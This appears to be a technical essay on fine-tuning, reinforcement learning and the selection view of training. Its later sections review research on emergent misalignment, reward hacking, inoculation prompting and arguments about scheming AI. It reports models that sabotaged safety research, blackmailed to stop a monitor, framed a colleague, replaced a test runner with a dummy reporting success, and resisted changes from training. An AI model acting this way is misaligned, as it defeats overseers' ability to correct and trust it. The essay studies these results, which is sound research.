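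We could get the same distribution without any training, by literal selection: we would draw answers from the pretrained model, keep every correct one, and keep each incorrect one with probability e^(−2) ≈ 0.14. About 45% of the answers we kept would be correct. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior, so an answer with a prior probability of zero stays at zero. Two answers with the same reward also keep their relative probabilities, so the optimum preserves any tendency of the pretrained model that does not affect the reward.

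The prior's influence depends on β. With β = 0.04, the exponential multiplies the weight of a fully rewarded answer by about 72 billion. If a nonsense string with a prior probability of one in a billion earned a reward of 1 and everything else earned 0, the string would get almost 99% of the probability. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that GRPO with a weak penalty, or none, sometimes ended up producing nonsense that earned reward.

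The formula describes the best possible result, which a training run may not reach. It also treats each prompt separately. A network uses the same weights for all prompts, so changing its answer to one prompt changes its answers to others. At the optimum, an answer with the highest reward never becomes less likely than before training. Yet Hayes and colleagues found test problems that models could no longer solve after reinforcement learning. Those problems were not in the training data, so the formula doesn't cover them. To predict what happens on new prompts, we need to know how the network generalizes from the prompts it trained on.

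### Replacing fine-tuning with random changes

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, applied guess and check to fine-tuning. Their method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model, adds different small random numbers to the weights of each copy, and scores the copies on a small set of problems. It keeps the best 50 and answers each new question with the most common answer among them. RandOpt uses no gradients or step-by-step updates.

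With the same amount of training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry tasks, using models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights. But RandOpt votes over 50 answers to each question, which takes 50 times as much computation as the single answer PPO and GRPO gave in the main comparison. When Gan and Isola let the other methods vote over 50 answers, the accuracy of those methods rose too, to about 79% on Countdown for a 7-billion-weight model.

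Gan and Isola define solution density as the probability that a random change to a model's weights raises its score on a task by at least some margin. Density grew steadily with size among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Pretraining was essential, since RandOpt stayed near zero accuracy when it started from untrained networks of any size. Most of the useful changes were specialists, which improved some tasks and made others worse. Gan and Isola call a neighbourhood of weights rich in such changes a thicket, and suggest thinking of pretrained weights as specifying a distribution over models from which one can pick.

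They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, random changes made the network continue a given curve in many different ways, some of them nearly correct. Without pretraining, small random changes hardly affected its predictions. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already continued lines almost perfectly, so random changes could hardly improve its predictions.

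Some of the gains were superficial. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-weight model reached 86.7% with RandOpt. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but answered in a format the checker rejected, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. Gan and Isola found that formatting accounted for a large part of GRPO's gains as well.

### The same gains with frozen weights

Dufour and colleagues reproduced the gains and then tested whether they depended on the weights. Changing a single block of layers was enough to recover much of the improvement. They next froze the model completely and changed only its logits, the scores from which it computes the probability of each possible next token. Each "copy" had its own random list of numbers, one per token, which it added to the logits at every step and for every question. If the original model gives token v the probability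 p(v), the copy behaves as if that probability were proportional to

p(v) · e^(σεᵥ)

where εᵥ is the random number for that token and σ sets the size of the changes. This has the same form as the optimum of the penalized objective, with a random number in place of the reward. Dufour and colleagues then kept the best copies and let them vote, as in RandOpt.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a 7-billion-weight model. The last column is for a simpler method, in which the unchanged model answers each question 50 times with some randomness and the most common answer becomes the final one. Of the other two methods, one kept the best 50 of 5,000 copies with changed weights, and the other kept the best 50 of 1,000 copies with changed logits.

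| Task | Original model | Random weights | Random logits | Voting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

With 1,000 copies instead of 5,000, random weights reached 74.7% on MATH-500. Dufour and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gan and Isola's own code and settings. Random logits raised MATH-500 accuracy from 51.0% to 72.7%, and random weights raised it to 70.0%. Across four models and seven tasks, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 cases.

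Voting can help this much because a model's most common answer can be right far more often than a single attempt. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. The most common of 50 answers is then almost always right. Voting alone worked less well for weaker models. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-weight model reached at most 34.3% by voting alone and 37.4% with random weights, so choosing the best copies did help there.

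### How often a single change helps

The vote's accuracy does not show how good each copy is. In one of Dufour and colleagues' tests, the best copy scored 11 points higher than the original model on the problems used to choose it, but only 2.4 points higher on new problems. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick lucky copies. When they averaged the weights of the selected copies into one model, it scored 62.0% on MATH-500, slightly below the original. The selected changes were also no more similar in direction than randomly chosen ones.

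Cendra and colleagues found the same problem when they searched for a single good copy using Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far to choose the next candidate. With 200 candidates, it matched or beat RandOpt with 1,000 in most settings. On GSM8K, it raised a 1.5-billion-weight model from 61.5% to 67.8% on the test problems, but on MATH-500 the chosen copies scored slightly below the original. In a GSM8K run where they checked all 200 candidates, accuracy on the selection problems rose from about 80% to 88% among the top candidates, while test accuracy stayed flat. On Countdown, one of ten runs with a 3-billion-weight model reached 34.5%, compared with an average of 19.7%, but later runs never found that region again.

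Gröger and colleagues measured how often selected copies of a model still do well on new problems, using 18 models. For each model and task, they drew 300 random changes at each of several sizes and kept the 20 changed copies that scored best on 32 problems. They then tested those 20 on 64 new problems and counted a copy as an expert if it still wrote fluently and scored at least ten points above the original model. On GSM8K, an average of 20% of the selected copies were experts, but the share was 87% for two models and at most 3% for ten. It did not rise consistently with model size, since a model with 27 billion weights had 12% and one with 3 billion had 87%.

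They also tried nine other behaviours, such as answering in French, writing like a pirate, repeating the input or applying a letter cipher. Only 1.3% of the selected copies were experts at these. No random change to any model produced an expert at answering in French, although training a single vector per layer moved the models towards it. A model can therefore have an ability that random changes to its weights almost never bring out.

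Part of Gan and Isola's claim holds up. After pretraining, the correct answer to many problems is among the model's likely outputs, so drawing several answers and choosing between them works well. Some single copies also do better on new problems, at least for some models and tasks. But the vote's success is only weak evidence that the surrounding weights are full of experts, because frozen weights give similar results. Dufour and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion weights, so their results do not cover the largest models, around which Gan and Isola found the most useful changes.

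Gradient descent is still needed to produce one improved model. Gan and Isola collected answers from the best 50 copies of a 1.5-billion-weight model and fine-tuned the original model on them with ordinary gradient descent. Selection supplied the training data, and fine-tuning steered the original model toward those answers. Its score on GSM8K rose from 58.8% to 74.9%, compared with 76.4% when the 50 copies voted.

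### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and found that the models then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it in four families of models, using the original study's insecure code, with secure code as a control. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another model rate how aligned the answers were, from 0 to 100.

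| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so fine-tuning on code accounts for some of their drop. But insecure code lowered every score much further. Other researchers produced the same effect with bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice.

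The training data don't require this result, because they fit both a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless and a model that is malicious in general. As with the red door, the two models differ only on inputs that training did not include. Costa and Vicente cite work suggesting that training reaches the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. This does not explain why the broad solution should be easier to reach.

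### Choosing a character

In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic proposed an answer in *The Persona Selection Model*. Pretraining text contains many kinds of people and fictional characters, and a model has to learn to simulate them to predict the text well. On their account, post-training then brings out and refines one such character, the Assistant, and users of an AI system are talking to something roughly like a character in a story.

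*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) applies this to insecure code. An assistant that inserts vulnerabilities into a user's program is probably malicious or sarcastic, so training on such examples makes those characters more likely, and they behave badly on other subjects too.

If fine-tuning worked like Bayes' rule, this could happen within a few examples. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99.9% probability to the Assistant being well-meaning and 0.1% to it being malicious, and that a well-meaning assistant would write a given piece of insecure code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so the probability of malice rises to about 5% after one example, 71% after two and 99% after three. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would be about equally likely to write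 it, and the odds would hardly change. This matches Anthropic's example of the model trained to cheat, which did not develop a desire for world domination when the researchers had asked it to cheat.

These numbers are invented, and gradient descent does not apply Bayes' rule to characters. The account therefore needs evidence that the characters exist inside the model before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning uses them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for such evidence with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into separate features that researchers can try to interpret. In four open models, fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those for safety and for the assistant's identity. Amplifying single features in aligned models made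 up to 62% of their answers misaligned, and adjusting the features in the opposite direction brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

The features could still be a by-product that appears only during misaligned training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying the relevant directions in a model's activations before any misaligned fine-tuning, then intervening on them, with random directions as a control. Changing what a model learned from documents also changes how it generalizes. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that training on documents that broke the link between reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) and bad behaviour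 removed the emergent misalignment that reward hacking had caused.

Other results fit the account less well. Costa and Vicente cite a study by Li and colleagues in which a prompt's distance from the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicted how harmful the answer would be afterwards. When the researchers instead prompted a model to act as an evil character, distance and behaviour were related differently. If fine-tuning simply switched the model to an evil character, the two relationships should be similar.

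Costa and Vicente's own experiment suggests that fine-tuning can also damage the model's ability to play characters, which they call persona-model collapse. They asked each model to answer a questionnaire about moral values in the role of 100 different people, repeating each question ten times. GPT-4o originally chose the highest or lowest rating in 19% of its answers, compared with 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent. The models lost no detectable accuracy on a general knowledge test, so this was not a broad loss of ability. If fine-tuning only changed the probabilities of existing characters, it would leave each character intact.

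### What each description predicts

On the persona account, fine-tuning selects among characters that one model can already simulate, and the prior over them comes from pretraining. The KL-penalized optimum similarly reweights answers the model can already give. In both cases, fine-tuning should work quickly when the model already has what the task needs, and have difficulty when it doesn't.

Gröger and colleagues tested this on simple rules. In one, the model had to give one of three answers depending on the number of vowels in a list of invented words. In another, the answer depended on the first letter. Before fine-tuning, they checked whether a linear classifier could read the correct answer from the model's activations. Across 24 combinations of rule and model, training one vector per layer never taught the model a rule that the classifier could not already find. In Llama-3.2-3B, for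 example, both methods succeeded on the first letter and stayed near chance (33%) on the vowel count.

But LoRA at rank 64 reached 55% on the vowel count with the same model, so training can add something that the original model does not represent in this simple way. Early in pretraining, after 9 billion tokens of text, LoRA taught OLMo-2-7B to answer in 40 to 42 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, while a trained vector per layer managed only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the vector managed 38 to 41. Which description fits therefore depends on how much pretraining the model has had. Later in pretraining, a constant vector per layer is enough to bring out an ability that LoRA had to build earlier.

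If training selects among models and one outcome dominates, different runs should also end in similar places. When Gröger and colleagues trained the per-layer vectors with different random seeds, models halfway between two results typically kept about 99% of the gain. But Juneja and colleagues found large loss barriers between copies of BERT that had learned different rules. The two results concern different things, because Gröger and colleagues measured whether a model showed the behaviour, not whether it followed the same rule on unusual inputs.

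The steering description predicts that gradient descent will use whatever route lowers the loss, whether or not it corresponds to a recognizable character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites two attempts to prevent misalignment by adding a penalty during training. One penalized the features associated with misalignment, but training had circumvented the penalty by the second pass through the data. The other penalized a direction associated with the unwanted trait, and the model came to represent the trait along other directions instead. Removing the persona subspace completely did hold up through a second pass. If the persona account were the whole explanation, penalizing the character should have been enough to prevent misalignment.

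The kernel view can connect the two descriptions. In the linear range, the pretrained model's tangent kernel determines how much training on one example changes the model's output on another. If insecure code and a question about power activate the same features for malice, the kernel value for the pair is large, so training on the code also changes the answer to the question. The persona account then describes what pretraining put into the kernel, and steering describes how the updates use it. If fine-tuning stays in the linear range, the order of the examples should matter little. One could test this by training several copies of one model on the same insecure code and ordinary examples, mixed together for some copies and in separate stages for others, until all fit both sets equally well, and then comparing how often each copy gives misaligned answers.

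## Reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data

In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data. Each update changes the model, which then generates the answers for the next update. Because the examples don't exist before training starts, we can't train copies of the model on the same examples in different orders.

### The policy gradient

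For a single prompt, let π_θ(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives the answer y, and let r(y) be the reward for that answer. Training tries to raise the average reward

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) · r(y)

The rewards don't depend on the weights, so the gradient is Σ_y r(y) · ∇π_θ(y). Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, we can write it as

∇J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) · r(y) · ∇log π_θ(y) = E[r(y) · ∇log π_θ(y)]

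where E is the average over answers that the model itself produces. This is the policy gradient. A computer estimates it by sampling some answers, multiplying each ∇log π_θ(y) by the reward, and adding the results to the weights with a learning rate. PPO and GRPO refine this method. The reward enters only as a multiplier, which is one reason some writers deny that a trained model pursues reward.

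In supervised training, the examples are fixed, so the set of models that fit them is determined before the first step. In on-policy training, the answers sampled at each step depend on the current weights, so the set of models that fit those answers isn't determined until the run ends. If the scoring rule is fixed, the expected reward J is a fixed function of the weights, and which models maximize it doesn't depend on the run. But the run provides information about J only through the answers it samples.

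Off-policy methods learn from answers that another policy μ produced, such as an older version of the model. We can still estimate the same gradient by weighting each answer by π_θ(y)/μ(y). With a fixed collection of answers, off-policy training is close to supervised training, but in practice the model often adds its own recent attempts to the collection.

### An example with two actions

Suppose a model chooses between two actions, and the better one earns Δ more than the other. It has a logit for each action and converts the logits to probabilities with a softmax. Let p be the probability of the better action. According to *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), the gradient on an action's logit is the action's probability times the difference between its value and the average value. The better action's value exceeds the average by (1 − p)Δ, so its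 gradient is

p(1 − p)Δ

With Δ = 1, this is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.001, so the push towards the better action is 250 times weaker when the model rarely tries it. If we instead gave the model the correct action as a training example, the gradient on that action's logit would be 1 − p, or 0.999 at p = 0.001.

The table shows how this affects training time, assuming very small steps, Δ = 1, and a fixed logit for the worse action. Time is the learning rate times the number of steps.

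| Starting p | Time to reach p = 0.5, policy gradient | Time to reach p = 0.5, supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 7.9 |

These figures use the exact gradient, but a real run has to estimate it from samples. At p = 0.001, a batch of 100 answers has about a 90% chance of not containing the better action. If it doesn't, and the worse action has zero reward, the update is zero. An action that the model never samples is never reinforced, however large its reward. By contrast, the KL-penalized optimum with β = 0.04 would give the better action nearly all the probability, even from a starting value of 0.001.

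The gradient can also be weak when we train off-policy. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that off-policy objectives also have plateaus, where learning nearly stops, if they are linear in the policy's probabilities and the policy uses a softmax. If we sample both actions equally often at p = 0.001, half of the samples contain the better action, but each gets a weight of only 0.002, so the expected gradient is the same as before. Learning can be faster if we drop the weights, since the better action is sampled much more often than it would be on-policy.

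Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, showed how this affects a model that has to learn several things. Their simplest model faces two situations, each with a different correct action, and one of its weights affects both. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations. Under the policy gradient, J₂ changes at the rate

2J₂²(1 − J₂)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

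If J₁ = 0.3 and J₂ = 0.05, this rate is about −0.005, so the model gets worse at the second task while it improves at the first. With supervised training from the same point, it improves at both. Schaul and colleagues found that on-policy runs often master one task, stall on a long plateau, and only then learn the other. The plateaus disappeared with supervised training or when a uniformly random policy chose the actions.

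In this model, the only stable endpoint is one where both tasks are solved, so the path affects how long learning takes but not where it would eventually end. If the developer stops training during a plateau, however, the path also affects the result.

### On-policy training and Demski's distinction

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski gives reinforcement learning as an example of a process in which earlier choices change how good later ones are. On-policy training fits this description in one respect, because each update changes which answers the model will produce and therefore which updates are possible afterwards. In supervised training, an example remains available whatever the network has learned.

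But Demski notes that people now often use reinforcement learning offline, to produce a capable agent. A bad answer in a coding exercise usually wastes only computation, unlike a bad pull in his bandit problem. So on-policy training is closer to control than supervised training is, but it isn't a pure case of control.

### Fixed points of a process that changes its own data

A defender of selection can answer that there are still certain models on which training can settle, and that training selects one of them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise with a theory of predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data produced by using a model with weights θ. The model is performatively stable if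 no other model has a lower loss on D(θ), so that retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.

In their simplest example, a coin carries a label X, which is +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the real probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X, where ε measures how much the prediction affects the coin. When the model is retrained on data produced under θ, the best-fitting new value of θ is μ + εθ. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and converges to μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.267. Retraining from θ = 1 gives 0.45, then 0.3125, then 0.278, and converges to the same value. The starting point has no lasting influence, even though the data depend on the model at every step.

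Once we account for the model's effect on the coin, the loss is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4 rather than at the stable point, with an average squared error of 0.170 instead of 0.179. The policy gradient accounts for this kind of effect because it differentiates the probabilities that generate the data. But it also has fixed points. In the two-action example, these are p = 1 and p = 0, where the gradient is zero. At p = 0, the model always chooses the worse action and so never collects data on the better one.

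Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curving upwards at least a minimum amount in every direction) and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) adds that deploying updated models too eagerly can shift the data enough to hurt convergence. The losses of large neural networks are not strongly convex in their weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of this problem by letting the data depend on the function the network computes instead of its weights.

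This theory supports the selection view only in a limited sense. If there is one fixed point and training reaches it, we can predict the result without following the run. If there are several, we need to know which starting points lead to each, and the model's own early behaviour helps explain the result.

### Early experience in reinforcement learning

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much early experience matters by training networks to make a simulated four-legged robot run. Their algorithm stores the robot's past experience and trains on samples from it. In one experiment, they collected 100 data points, updated the network 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. The network still had not recovered after almost a million further data points.

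Nobody trains this way in practice, but a network also performed poorly under a milder version, with nine updates for each step of experience instead of the usual one. When Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to a freshly initialized network, the new network quickly approached the best possible performance. The data were good enough, but the first network could no longer learn from them. This is strong evidence that the path matters, since the two networks had access to the same early data and differed in their weights.

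Nikishin and colleagues found that periodically resetting part or all of the network, while keeping the stored experience, improved results. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, the average of the middle half of the scores rose from 0.380 to 0.478. On robot control tasks, it rose from 501 to 656 with one algorithm and from 569 to 762 with another. Also deleting the stored experience hurt performance.

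Researchers call the broader problem loss of plasticity, meaning that a network becomes less able to learn from new data. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, review more than 50 proposed remedies and find that general regularization often works better than methods designed for reinforcement learning. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* cites work that links plasticity loss to growing weights, which make each training step smaller relative to the weights, and notes that it also occurs in supervised learning when the data change over time. The problem therefore doesn't depend on the model generating its own data, although reinforcement learning makes changing data hard to avoid.

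These experiments used small networks that started from random weights. A pretrained language model has already learned most of what it needs, so early reinforcement learning may affect its abilities less, though it could still influence which habits the model acquires.

### The same rewarded behaviour under different instructions

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of language models that learned reward hacking while training on coding tasks. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals in unrelated settings. When the training instructions presented the hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to hack but did not become broadly misaligned. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has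 since used the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with a 70-billion-weight Llama model and 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They trained it with GRPO, five times for each set of instructions. They scored misalignment using conversations led by an automated auditor and two scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. The runs that learned to cheat without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs whose instructions included the line "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" also learned to cheat, but scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

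The two-action example suggests a partial explanation. Suppose a model cheats 1% of the time under ordinary instructions and 60% of the time when the instructions permit it. Permission raises the initial gradient on the cheating logit from about 0.01 to 0.24, so the model learns to cheat sooner. But the logit has to rise by only 4.2 to reach 99% cheating, instead of 9.2, so training changes the model less. Anthropic researchers found that prompts that elicit a behaviour more strongly tend to inoculate against it better, though the correlation was noisy.

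Another experiment by Jose and Stastny shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even in debates. It also learned to cheat sooner than the original model, so by the same arithmetic it should have changed less. Yet its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than the runs without the documents.

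They suggest that the documents failed because pretraining had already linked reward hacking with misalignment, and adding a new link is easier than overriding an old one. Documents that linked reward hackers to consequentialist ethics, a connection the model did not already make, did lead the model to give more consequentialist answers after it learned to cheat.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success with a link that did not compete with another. They invented a token and trained a 120-billion-weight model on documents saying that AI systems may behave badly where the token appears. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the instructions. Without the token, 17% of the model's answers to other kinds of question were misaligned, compared with 41% for a model that had not seen the documents. They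 also report reduced misalignment in reinforcement learning. The method did not outperform inoculation prompting, and the results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion weights.

### How far the reward-hacking result extends

Other groups found less misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic study with four open models of 7 to 120 billion weights. When the instructions described the hacks, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, but the average misalignment rate among the most misaligned runs was only 4.0% to 6.4%. When the models had learned about the hacks only from documents, the two Olmo models still learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. The two-action example predicts the GPT-OSS result if those models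 almost never tried the hacks.

Golechha and colleagues also found that runs from the same starting model differed. After training on the documents, one run of the 7-billion-weight model framed the colleague in 65% of tests and another in 39%. The researchers measured no benefit from inoculation prompting, but the overall rates were so low that a benefit would be hard to detect.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on more varied coding tasks without telling them about any hacks. Both learned to cheat, and one GPT-OSS strategy was to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating partly carried over to new tasks, but the models scored about zero on tests of broader misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov then reversed the inoculation by telling a model partway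 through training that cheating was a clear sign of misalignment. Its reward fell briefly and recovered, and its scores on the misalignment tests hardly changed.

Both models do become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition, but they can't rule out that their training was too short or poorly tuned.

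Inoculation can also hide misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models that looked aligned on standard tests still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and the effect was weaker but still present when the model had generated the training examples itself, as in on-policy training.

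The effect of the instructions is consistent with both selection and steering. Permission to cheat is part of the input, so it changes which models fit. A model that cheats only when allowed to would fit the inoculated runs but not the ordinary ones, much as writing insecure code is poor evidence of malice when the user asked for it. The documents are a better test because they change the starting model. A defender of selection can say that the documents changed the prior, but Jose and Stastny's results show that we can't find out what that prior is by asking the model what it believes.

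### Models that influence their own training

In supervised training, a network affects its later updates only through its errors on examples that someone else chose. In on-policy training, it also produces the answers that are scored. Jose and Stastny cite research showing that a model aware of being trained may act to limit how training changes it. This differs from loss of plasticity, in which the network can no longer learn well from the data it has.

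If training is a selection among models, such a model is another kind of model that can do well in training. But selection normally assumes that the candidates don't affect the test. If the model's choices determine which behaviours the scorer sees, a behaviour the model withholds gets neither reward nor penalty. The set of models that fit then depends partly on the model that training was supposed to change.

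The steering description already allows for feedback that depends on the current model. It is harder to apply when the model may be giving good answers to avoid a larger change, because we can no longer assume that more feedback brings the model closer to what the developer wants. The timing of the feedback then matters too. Correcting an unwanted tendency may work before the model can recognize training, but later it may change only how the model behaves when it believes it is being trained.

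## Arguments about AI goals that count the models that fit

Some forecasts about AI goals compare the kinds of model that would do well in training and predict that we will get the most common kind, ignoring the course of training. The best-known version is in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023). He assumes that developers have trained a model that pursues goals and understands the training process, and asks which goals it will have.

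Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period of activity that training scores. Carlsmith describes four kinds of model that would earn a high reward. A training saint wants gold coins in the episode, as the developers intended. A misgeneralized model wants something that coincided with the coins in training, such as round gold objects if every round gold object was a coin. A reward seeker wants the reward itself. A schemer wants something beyond the episode, such as the largest possible number of paperclips over all time, and collects coins because it expects good performance to help it gain power later.

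### The strict and hazy counting arguments

What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument has four steps:

1. Saints, misgeneralized models and reward seekers need fairly specific goals to earn a high reward.
2. A schemer can earn a high reward with almost any long-term goal, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue it.
3. In this sense, there are more schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn a high reward.
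4. So, other things being equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

The first three steps only describe the set of models that fit. The fourth assumes that training selects from this set and is about equally likely to produce any model in it. Carlsmith doubts this assumption, because schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect which one SGD produces. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we still can't conclude that Bob ate Chinese food, since he may prefer Mexican. If we don't know his tastes, we may be inclined to spread our guesses evenly over cuisines instead of restaurants.

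Counting the models that fit can also leave out how strongly training selects. Most arrangements of car parts are not cars, yet factories build cars reliably. Carlsmith uses a made-up ratio of 2^100 schemer-like goals to every goal that is not schemer-like. If each gradient step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and as he understands it, a very large training run may have more than a million steps. This reply to the counting argument still treats each step as a filter on a set of candidates.

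Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still earn a high reward, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids schemers, we should take the possibility seriously. This version assumes only that training has no strong tendency away from schemers, not that all the models are equally likely. The number of goals still matters, because Carlsmith wouldn't give the same weight to a model with one specific goal, such as performing well to get its developers a raise. He calls the argument unprincipled, but it accounts for much of his estimate of about 25% that training of the kind he describes would produce a schemer.

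### Simplicity and the low-path-dependence case

The simplicity argument adds the claim that SGD favours simple models. Since a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, the argument goes, some schemer will probably have a simpler goal than any model that shares the developers' goals. It also treats training as selection, assuming that training can find this simpler goal anywhere among the models that fit, whatever the model was like earlier.

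Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) develops the argument for the case of low path dependence, where similar training runs converge on the same simple solution. He cites grokking and Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling as evidence that training has low path dependence, and he leans slightly towards that view. He also assumes that developers keep adding examples that expose the model's mistakes until it has to understand fully what they want, at which point three kinds of model could perform perfectly.

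| Kind of model | What its goal has to specify | Extra reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned: wants what the developers want | The developers' whole goal | None |
| Corrigibly aligned: wants to find out what they want and do it | Where to look for what they want | A little |
| Deceptively aligned: a schemer | Any long-term goal | Working out why to cooperate for now |

Hubinger divides each model into a picture of the world, a procedure for planning, and a goal. All three kinds of model need about the same picture and procedure, so they differ in complexity mainly because of their goals. The internally aligned model's goal gets longer as the developers' wishes get more complicated, while the schemer's doesn't. A simplicity bias should therefore eventually favour the schemer. A bias towards fast computation would favour the other two, but Hubinger thinks such a bias makes models worse.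 In one experiment with language models that translate text, the smallest model that fitted the training data had about the worst loss on new data.

Misgeneralized models are missing from the table because Hubinger assumed that training had exposed them. With less thorough training, a simplicity bias could favour them. In CoinRun, for example, where the coin was always at the right-hand end, heading right may be a simpler rule than recognizing a coin. So a simplicity bias could favour an aligned model if the developers' goal is simple, a proxy-following model if the examples never separate the proxy from the goal, and a schemer if the goal is complicated and the examples are thorough. Hubinger's best guess was that training favours schemers by default, but he didn't know by how much. He thought an advantage of 10 bits (a factor of about 1,000) might be easy to overcome, while one of 10,000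 bits might require fundamental changes to training.

Carlsmith thinks schemers gain only a small advantage from having simpler goals. All the models need a concept of what the developers want, so a schemer saves only the parameters that would connect that concept to its motivation. If a model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to point to any of them. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion. By contrast, if working out why to cooperate takes 10 of the 10,000 consecutive steps that a model can perform, it uses 0.1% of them. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably lose more from the extra reasoning than they gain from a simpler goal.

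Whether 50 bits is small depends on how simplicity affects training. If simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other work, as Carlsmith finds most plausible, saving 50 parameters is negligible. But if training samples from a prior in which each extra bit halves a model's probability, 50 bits make the schemer about 10^15 times as likely. Even then, with a million training examples and a loss that measures log probability, an average loss just 0.000035 higher would cancel this advantage. The argument therefore relies heavily on the assumption that schemers perform exactly as well as other models.

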